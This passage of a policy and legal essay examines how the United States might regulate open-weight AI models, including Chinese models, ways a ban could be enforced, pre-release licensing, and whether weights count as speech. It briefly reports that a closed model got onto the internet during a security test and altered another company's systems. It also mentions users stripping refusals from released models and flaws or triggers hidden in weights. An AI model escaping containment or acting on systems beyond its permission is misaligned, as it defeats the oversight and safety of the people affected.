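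Censorship is better documented. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes research in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", meaning answers shaped to suit the Chinese government. This hardly affects the accountant's tax files, but it would matter much more to a school that used the model to teach history. Running the model offline wouldn't remove the slant, because it is in the weights.

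The damage a hidden flaw could do depends mostly on what people let the model do. A model that summarises documents on an offline computer can produce a bad summary, which the user may catch. Anysphere's customers put code written by its model into their products, so a subtle flaw could spread to many machines. A flawed AI agent with access to a company's network could take harmful actions on that network directly.

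Uren complained in Lawfare that this part of the report is vague about concrete risks, since any AI system might have hidden flaws. That is fair, but the usual precautions have limits. DoorDash, for example, checks model files against cryptographic hashes. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the developer published it, but not that the original was free of hidden flaws. A developer who answers to a rival government also has a motive to plant a flaw, which Meta does not. This is a much stronger reason to keep Chinese models away from power stations and military networks, where one failure could do serious damage, than to take one away from someone summarising invoices.

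### Dependence

The chairmen most often compare AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. A House committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products until people lose track of its origin.

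This has already happened outside the United States. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, which had government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that such dependence gives China leverage and spreads security flaws and Chinese ideology, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS 2026). The House chairmen add that the terms of access are already getting worse. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

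The Huawei comparison is less convincing on how hard it is to switch suppliers. Carriers had to send crews to replace equipment on towers, whereas a company can often replace a model by pointing its software at a different one. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded Chinese model could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Beijing also cannot withdraw the weights that Airbnb already has. It can withhold the next version, which would hurt over time, but Airbnb would have a working model while it looked for a substitute.

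Uren thinks the larger danger is that Chinese models win because they are cheap and good enough, and his remedy is better American ones. The committees also recommend this, through a national programme that would give developers of open models public computing power, lawful access to leading American models for training, and the government as a customer. Ro Khanna, the China committee's senior Democrat, told Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, "We've got to lead on open-source in America and for the world". The Manhattan Institute would let AI companies cooperate against security threats without breaking antitrust law if they agreed to release open-weight models regularly. These proposals would reduce dependence on China, but they would also put more capable models on private hardware, which is what people worried about misuse fear.

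### How far they would go

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has proposed the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency examine the most powerful models for up to 60 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Another of his bills would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices.

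The House committees made 12 recommendations. These would ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. The committees also want a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. With these, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot without an investigation. Under all of these measures, the accountant could still run Kimi K3 for her private clients, though she might have to stop if she took on federal contract work. Congress had not enacted any of them when the report came out.

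Trump administration officials considered going further in 2025. The Week's *China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future* describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Since no company can honestly guarantee the security of any model, the order might have worked much like a ban on hosting Chinese models.

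Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the most drastic measure in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. His *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Congress has not passed, would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, with no exception for private use. TechInformed (2025) reported that people who downloaded R1 could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under the bill. Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025) that it would do more to hold back American research than to protect it.

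Senator Josh Hawley's office justified his bill in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) by saying that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" will ultimately help China against the United States. That is a reasonable objection to paying for DeepSeek's app or typing secrets into it. But the bill would also treat someone who downloads the weights for free and runs them offline as a smuggler, even though that person sends DeepSeek neither money nor data.

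## The case for controlling release and leaving private use alone

Some people who worry about dangerous models favor release control, which would regulate the developers who publish weights and the companies that distribute them. They would leave private users alone, because the government can't find out what people run at home without searching or watching many who have done nothing wrong. Senator Hawley's bill, by contrast, would punish people for downloading a free file. Release control would let people keep any model they already have, though it might stop them from getting the next one.

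Release control is worth having only if it keeps some dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Suppose a company publishes a model that fits on a gaming card, a federal agency then finds that it reliably helps novices make a pathogen, and Congress bans it. The government could try to enforce the ban in six places.

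| Place | Who enforces | Cheapest way round | What fails once copies exist | Lawful use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export officials and customs | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad | Existing chips can run the model | Gaming and all other computing on the restricted chips |
| Developers | A federal reviewer, with fines | A leak, or publishing from abroad | Nobody can recall the weights | Everyone's use of the model, including defenders' |
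| Hosting sites | An agency that orders removals | BitTorrent or a foreign site | Copies stay on disks | Harmless altered versions |
| Cloud companies | The Commerce Department, through customer checks | A foreign cloud, or buying a machine | Private machines are out of reach | Use by firms that can't afford hardware |
| Internet providers | Courts or a regulator ordering blocks | A VPN, for a few dollars a month | Offline models send no traffic | Everything else on a blocked site |
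| Homes | Police with warrants | Keeping quiet | Police can't tell who has a copy | Private use, and the privacy of people searched by mistake |

### From chips to internet providers

Chip controls are a poor way to enforce this ban, because the model already exists and many gaming computers can run it. They are better suited to slowing the development of the next model. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that good controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train advanced AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models. Both can be right, because a delay may be useful even if the model eventually appears.

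A rule on developers works best, provided it takes effect before publication. An American developer has staff, customers and bank accounts within reach of a court, so it would rarely gain by defying an order. But a model's weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had shared the files over BitTorrent. After a leak or a release, an order to the developer can only prevent the release of later versions.

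Hugging Face would probably obey an order to take the banned model down, but it would struggle to find every copy. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so every compressed or fine-tuned version has a different one. The Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. The site could look for distinctive details of the model's design, which is how people found DeepSeek inside Rakuten's model, but it would then also remove harmless versions, such as one trained to translate Welsh.

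Hosts could instead check who their users are. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to run such checks, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Identity checks would deter some people who don't want a record of the download, but they wouldn't stop someone with valid ID from downloading the file and passing it on.

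Some cloud companies, such as Together AI and Fireworks, run open models for their customers, so they know which models are in use and could drop a banned one the same day. Companies that rent out bare machines normally don't look at what customers run on them, but they know who is paying and for how many chips. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers overrate chips and should pay more attention to cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring.

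That makes sense for very large models. Even the official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs at least eight H100s, and most people who want that much hardware will rent it. The banned model in this example needs only one gaming card, so someone who wanted one recipe would not need to rent anything.

Internet providers are poorly placed to enforce rules about files. The accountant's connection to Hugging Face is encrypted, so her provider can see that she downloaded about 17 GB but not which model she chose. The provider could block the whole site, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025. To block one file, it would have to break the encryption that also protects her banking. She could get round a block with a VPN, a service that routes her traffic through another country. In 2012 Congress shelved a bill that would have let courts order action against foreign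 piracy sites, after thousands of websites protested.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a ban would be worthwhile despite these gaps. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break these laws. Outlawing a dangerous model would drive it underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

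MacCarthy is surely right about ordinary companies, but they were never going to make a pathogen. He also says that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on a big cloud company's servers, which isn't true of a small model that spreads by BitTorrent. Suppose the ban cut the number of users from a million to 100,000. If everyone who gave up was harmless, the danger would be the same. It would fall only if some would-be attackers were too lazy or unskilled to find another copy. Some probably would be, but music file sharing continued even after record companies sued about 35,000 Americans for it between 2003 and 2008.

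### Offline use at home

If the accountant downloads the model before the ban and then unplugs the network cable, no company can report what she does with it. *AI Goes Off the Grid* describes such models as "invisible to regulators". Police would normally need a warrant to search her computer, and a judge would issue one only if police had specific facts suggesting it held evidence of a crime.

In 1992, federal agents in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house and detected heat from the lamps over his cannabis plants. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that this was a search that required a warrant. A graphics card running an AI model also gives off heat, and an RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, but it can draw as much when its owner plays a demanding game.

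Suppose one in 100 owners of powerful gaming cards has the banned model, and the police can use electricity records to flag 90% of those owners, but also flag 10% of the others. Among 10,000 owners, they would flag 90 who have the model and 990 who don't, so only one in 12 flagged owners would have it. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the accuracy of the method, since nobody has shown that electricity records can distinguish AI from games this well. Because nearly everyone who has the model is harmless, the police would mostly catch people like the accountant.

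Her computer could report her instead, if Microsoft and Apple built a scanner for banned weights into their operating systems. In 2021 Apple announced a similar plan to have iPhones check photos against known child sexual abuse images before upload, but it dropped the plan after privacy experts objected. A scanner for weights would have to run on nearly every computer in the country. It could easily miss a fine-tuned copy, and Linux users could remove it because they are free to alter their operating system. The tracking features in the Chip Security Act wouldn't help either, because a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is running.

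Child sexual abuse images are a counterexample, since possessing them at home is a crime and police enforce the law. But many cases begin when an online service recognises an image and reports it, so enforcement depends heavily on offenders going online. Sharing and keeping the images also harms the children in them, whereas model weights stored on a disk harm nobody until someone uses them.

A possession ban would have one practical use. If police seized a suspected poisoner's computer for some other reason and found the model, prosecutors could charge him without proving what he meant to do with it. Many of these cases could instead be covered by making it an offence to possess the model with intent to commit a crime, as the law does with burglary tools. That would not criminalise people who keep the model for harmless purposes. Supporters of release control have to accept that prosecutors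 would sometimes fail to prove intent.

### Testing before release

The Trump administration runs a voluntary review of powerful new models, which apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy would include them, have Congress make the review mandatory, and ban models that fail. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. In August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publication should exempt it from the same tests. If anything, the tests should be stricter, because Meta couldn't withdraw the model afterwards.

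Critics say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. This isn't very convincing, because a company that hosts a model can notice such attempts and close the user's account. A better reply is that evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them.

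OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that OpenAI delayed the release and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It then concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and published it. Users have since made hundreds of versions that don't refuse anything. If OpenAI's tests were sound, those versions added little danger. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

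Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a common standard to replace each developer's own judgment. *Beyond the Binary* (2025) proposes a tiered system with stricter conditions for more capable models. Evaluators would assess a model's capabilities and decide whether its developer could release it safely under current conditions or would need extra safeguards first. In high-stakes fields, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are now.

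"Current conditions" include how well society can defend itself. Özcan and colleagues, for instance, want companies that make DNA to screen their orders more rigorously, because a person with a virus's genetic sequence may still need someone to make the DNA. A model could therefore fail the test this year and pass once screening improves. This is sensible, and it gives developers who want to publish a reason to support better defences.

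The proposal to limit some weights to verified users is less convincing. Meta tried a version of it with LLaMA, and the files leaked. If each of 1,000 verified users had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. It would be safer to keep the weights on a secure server where approved researchers could work with them without downloading them, but this would give up most of what people want from open weights.

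Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a "moving target", the models already available. Suppose a regulator approved any model no more than 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one people could already download. After eight releases at that limit, the most dangerous model would be more than twice as dangerous as at the start (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1). A fixed limit would prevent this, but it could also stop an American company from publishing something people could already get from a Chinese one, which would not improve safety.

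A tiered rule also has to define a publisher. If the accountant fine-tunes Muse Glimmer on tax law and posts the result, she has published a model. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act generally treat people who modify a general-purpose model as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A similar rule in America would exempt her, but it would also exempt someone who posted a version with the refusals removed, because removing them takes so little computing. That gap matters much less if the regulator has already tested the original without its refusals.

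*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests borrowing from existing licensing systems: the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs, the staged approval of new drugs, and the accident-prevention rules for nuclear plants. These regulators can correct a mistaken approval later. The aviation agency, for example, certified Boeing's 737 MAX and then grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. No one can recall model weights once they are published, so a regulator of open models would have good reason to refuse approval more often.

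The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, sorts developers mainly by size. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Licensed outside organisations would continuously assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would protect small companies from costs they can't afford. But a small company can publish a dangerous model, and Moonshot probably falls well below the revenue threshold.

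The Manhattan Institute proposes an incentive instead. Companies would get antitrust protection if they agreed to publish each model only after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. A company that didn't want the protection could presumably still publish without asking anyone. This avoids most of the free-speech problem, but it doesn't stop a reckless developer who has no interest in the protection.

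### Permission to publish

Lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech. If they are, requiring permission to publish them is a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This is prudent, because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system if it decided that weights were speech.

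The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, had shown a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, and the Court overturned his conviction. It ruled that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must also prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide promptly.

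Under similar rules, an agency might have 60 days to approve a model or take the developer to court, where it would have to prove that the model was dangerous. If the agency did neither, the developer could publish the model.

The *Freedman* rules conflict with the main argument for release control. A film censor who misses a deadline may let the public see an obscene film, but a model reviewer who misses one lets out weights that can't be recalled. People who worry about irreversible releases want doubtful models held back, while the *Freedman* rules would allow their release. The best compromise may be to give reviewers more time for a narrow class of models, such as those that score well on tests of pathogen design, and to apply the ordinary deadline to the rest.

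Courts might accept weaker protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large gatherings in its parks without following all the *Freedman* rules, because the permits didn't depend on what people wanted to say, officials had to follow clear standards, and applicants could go to court. A licence that depended only on a model's measured ability to break into computers might qualify for the same treatment, but one that depended on a model's political slant almost certainly would not.

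The government has recently offered few of these protections. Its June order to Anthropic was an unpublished letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports that by mid-October the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models either. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that, without statutory limits, officials could punish a company for a model they thought "too woke".

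A statute with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would answer much of this. According to Amuse on X, the FRONTIER Act would allow emergency restrictions when catastrophe was imminent and let developers seek review by the agency and, within limits, the courts. Such a law would not satisfy people who think the government should never decide in advance what anyone may publish. Even a careful statute might fail. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

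### Developers abroad

Chinese developers can publish models without permission from the US government. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by the Manhattan Institute, estimates that the best Chinese open models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If a federal licensing system stopped American companies from publishing a model with dangerous hacking skills, a Chinese company might publish a similar one about half a year later, which would make the benefit of licensing modest.

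Strict rules might also help Chinese developers. The free-market R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June order helped them by taking Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days, which showed customers that Washington could switch off American AI. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the United States could do this "from one day to the next". It seems plausible that the order helped Chinese developers, though their models were already gaining customers because they were cheap.

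Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still do some good after that, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order reached such a chokepoint because Anthropic ran the models itself. For a Chinese open model, Washington can still restrict the chips that train its successor and the American companies that host it or rent out machines to run it.

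MacCarthy would require every developer, American or foreign, to meet American safety rules before its models, open or closed, could be offered in the American market. This would probably work on a company that earned a lot from American customers. It would work less well on one that gave its weights away, as the Chinese developers did when Airbnb and DoorDash used their models without paying them. Such a developer might still comply to protect its reputation or its paid services.

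In the longer term, MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He notes that the two countries' police already cooperate against online scam centres and child abuse networks. Both governments stand to gain, because Chinese hospitals are as vulnerable to a new virus as American ones.

China might also restrict its own models. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes reported talks in July between the Chinese commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls that might limit sending weights abroad. The government later proposed new controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so yet. If it did, fewer Chinese models would reach American computers. But Beijing also wants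 to protect its companies' lead, so it might hold back its most competitive models and let dangerous ones through.

Even an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the French developer Mistral. Mistral has reportedly committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code focuses on safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can do little to monitor open weights afterwards.

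## Whether weights, and running them, count as speech

If Congress made Kimi K3 illegal, the accountant in Ohio would probably turn to the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Whether the amendment helped her would depend on which act the law banned, such as posting an altered version of the model online, keeping a copy on her disk, running it, or sending a client something it had written. An argument that protects one of these acts may not protect another.

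Judges also have to separate whether the First Amendment covers an activity from whether it permits a rule restricting that activity. It doesn't cover bank robbery, even if the robber means it as a protest. If it doesn't cover running a model either, rational-basis review applies. If it does, the rule must pass intermediate or strict scrutiny, which some rules do. A court could therefore hold that weights are speech and still uphold the ban.

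As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether publishing, possessing or running model weights is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges that AI regulation may face, notes that the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software is speech, or on text written by language models. Both sides of the debate therefore argue from older cases about computer code.

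### Three cases about code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or his academic paper about it, and he sued. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. The majority distinguished source code, the text programmers write and read, from object code, the version a computer executes. Cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, so the majority treated it as expression and the licensing rule as a prior restraint. The majority took no position on object code. The dissenting judge thought Snuffle was a tool for encrypting messages, even if academics could learn from reading it.

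People often cite *Bernstein* for the slogan "code is speech", but the opinion is not binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case later in 1999 and withdrew the opinion. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his code, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Although the bookkeeper in Billings lives in the Ninth Circuit, she could cite the opinion only for its persuasive value.

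A better precedent for the accountant is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court reasoned that programmers exchange ideas through source code much as musicians do through a score, even though most people can't read either one. But it didn't strike down the export rule he challenged. It sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the code's function could count in the government's favour. *Junger* also concerned text that a person had written, so the accountant would have to persuade a judge to extend it to numbers that a machine had computed.

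*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports both sides. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. That goes further than *Bernstein*, and it helps anyone who wants protection for a file that people can't easily read. However, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act banned Corley's program because it could decrypt DVDs, and the court held that this capability was not speech. It therefore applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban.

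### What the Third Circuit added

The most important recent ruling concerns files for making guns on a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including those for a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital files that can program a printer to make a gun. The company sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

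In February 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause wrote for the panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but that courts shouldn't assume it does. Whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas, and "purely functional code" isn't covered.

Krause borrowed an objection to *Junger* from the law professor Orin Kerr. The court had protected source code because it conveys ideas about programming, but Kerr argued that almost anything conveys ideas about itself. Kicking someone in the shins, for example, conveys what a kick in the shins is. Krause also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because writing a score doesn't make a task happen. She thought code was closer to an aeronautical chart, which courts treat as a product even though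 it conveys information, because pilots rely on it as they rely on a compass.

Her opinion lists what a court should look at: the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates. The court has not applied this test to a model, but the comparison might run as follows:

| What the court looks at | Bernstein's source code | Weights posted for the public |
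|---|---|---|
| Technical form | Text that programmers read | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| How people use it | They study, criticise and run it | Most run it, and some researchers study it |
| Who communicates with whom | One cryptographer with another | Mostly a user with a machine |
| Purpose | To explain a method and to encrypt | To generate text, images, code or actions |
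| What it communicates | How the method works | Perhaps the developer's choices about training |

On this test, an ordinary release of weights would probably fall outside the First Amendment. But the ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. The panel never decided whether the gun files were speech. It dismissed the case because the complaint didn't explain what the files were or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add the details. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the ruling. Everytown's lawyers had filed a brief in the case for a gun-safety group. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* more accurately describes the decision as a ruling on what the company had pleaded.

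Commentators disagree about whom the ruling helps. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because the court agreed that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, calls the test "a new obstacle". Both seem right, because a company with good evidence that people use its code to exchange ideas has a new precedent to cite, while a company without such evidence may lose before the government has to justify anything.

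The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to The Firearm Blog, the company argues that other appeals courts wait to consider what code does until they decide whether a restriction is justified. The difference could settle a case about weights, because the government would at least have to defend its rule with evidence under *Junger* but might not have to under the Third Circuit's approach. But the Supreme Court could take the case and still avoid the issue, because the first question in Blackman and Flores's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is whether the lawsuit belonged in Texas or New Jersey. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on the petition a week later.

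### Publishing weights

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument for protecting publication. It divides an AI system into algorithms, which are instructions, and weights, which are data. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about distributing instructions. But Paradis argues that a language model's weights encode an enormous body of human writing, and that the people who choose that writing exercise judgment as the editor of an anthology does. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws that target the size, development or release of language models. He doesn't claim this for models of protein folding or Go, which he would treat as scientific data.

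Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD player turns the pits back into one particular song that a musician chose to record. Muse Glimmer's weights may produce a sonnet or a tax letter, depending on what the user asks for, and Meta chose neither. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts its source material far more than a recording does, but he sees nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter.

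He also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show. This supports his argument, since choosing training data is at least a similar activity. But the Court returned the case to the lower courts on other grounds and didn't settle whether strict or intermediate scrutiny should apply to such choices.

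The case against protection starts from what people do with weights. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't make sense of the weights without running them or analysing them by computer. He argues that people write source code partly for one another but share weights so that machines can use them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that no person writes the weights. The three think weights fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test, which treats conduct as expression when someone means to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it.

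Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by comparing a model to a skyscraper. Architects and engineers exchange ideas through the plans, but that doesn't make the elevator shafts speech. They would protect the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not the weights.

Rozenshtein and his allies have the better argument about an ordinary release like Muse Glimmer's, but it rests on how people usually use weights, and there are exceptions. A researcher who claims to have found a hidden trigger inside a small model might post the weights so that others can check. She would be using them much as Bernstein's colleagues used Snuffle, and because the Third Circuit's test depends on use, a court might well protect her and not Meta. Rozenshtein makes a similar exception for someone who posts weights to protest AI regulation. He says the First Amendment would cover the protest,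 though the government could still win, as it did against the man who burned his draft card.

The likely level of review depends on how the rule is written. If a federal law barred the release of models that could break into computers unaided, a judge in Ohio would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and a judge in New Jersey might apply only rational-basis review. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defend California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill on powerful models, arguing that it would have restricted weights because of what they do. If the law instead barred models that praised the Chinese Communist Party, strict scrutiny would almost certainly apply and the law would fail.

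Rules aimed at biological weapons are harder to classify. A regulator finds out whether a model can help make a pathogen by reading what it writes, so a developer could argue that the test depends on content. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to prepare for strict scrutiny. They think a narrow rule could survive it, since the Supreme Court has said that "narrowly tailored" does not mean "perfectly tailored".

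### Permission to publish, and claims of national security

Even if weights are speech, courts might accept a licensing system that had the protections Vagle recommends. They are much less willing to let the government forbid a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and Mark and Scher treat this as the standard.

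In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did find the danger great enough, and blocked an article that *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled. Someone who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model could cite this case, because the harm the judge feared was also catastrophic and permanent. But an opponent could cite it just as well to show that such orders stop working once anyone else publishes.

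The government's evidence would also be weaker than it was in 1979. Everyone knew then that hydrogen bombs worked, but the government would have to infer from tests what a new model might help someone do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential. The break-in at Hugging Face ten months later gives the government some evidence, at least about hacking, but it did far less harm than a hydrogen bomb could, and the models involved were closed.

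Judges defer to the government on security, as *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) shows. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach a Kurdish group and a Tamil group to resolve disputes peacefully. The US government had designated both as terrorist organisations, and federal law forbade giving them "material support". The Supreme Court accepted that the teaching was speech but upheld the law anyway. The government didn't have to show that either group was about to attack the United States.

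Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would support restrictions on open models, because a dangerous model gives terrorists resources they would otherwise lack. But the Court stressed that the law applied to help people gave to the listed groups or coordinated with them, and that anyone remained free to speak independently. A company that publishes a model for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, even if terrorists download it.

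*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) looks like a closer precedent for a ban on Chinese models. The Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, then used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users.

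That concern doesn't apply to an offline copy of Kimi K3, so officials would need another reason, such as hidden flaws in the weights, and some evidence that the flaws existed. TikTok's owner could, in principle, have met the government's demand by selling the app, whereas a sale of Moonshot would leave the published weights unchanged. The ruling helps the government mainly by showing that the Court will apply the softer test to a law about a foreign adversary's technology when the justification is unrelated to what anyone says.

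In *Corley*, *Holder* and *TikTok*, the courts accepted or assumed that the First Amendment applied, and the government still won. Establishing that weights are speech would force the government to justify a ban, which is a significant protection, but a court could still uphold the ban. Mark and Scher cite several more government wins, including one against an engineer who was charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software and argued that code was speech.

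### Receiving and keeping a copy

The accountant has a stronger claim when she downloads a model than when she publishes one, because the Supreme Court has long protected readers as well as speakers. In the early 1960s, Corliss Lamont wanted to read *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. The Post Office withheld "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down this requirement in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Many people would have hesitated to put their names on a government list of readers of communist propaganda, even though the card was easy to fill in.

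A law that made Americans register before downloading a Chinese model would have a similar effect. It wouldn't matter that Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whose argument Mark and Scher summarise, points out that the Court has protected the speech of foreign propagandists, and even of the dead, for the sake of their audiences.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) applied this right to the home. Officers searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking and found three obscene films instead. The Court overturned his conviction for possessing them, although Georgia could have punished someone for selling them. It wrote that the state "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch.

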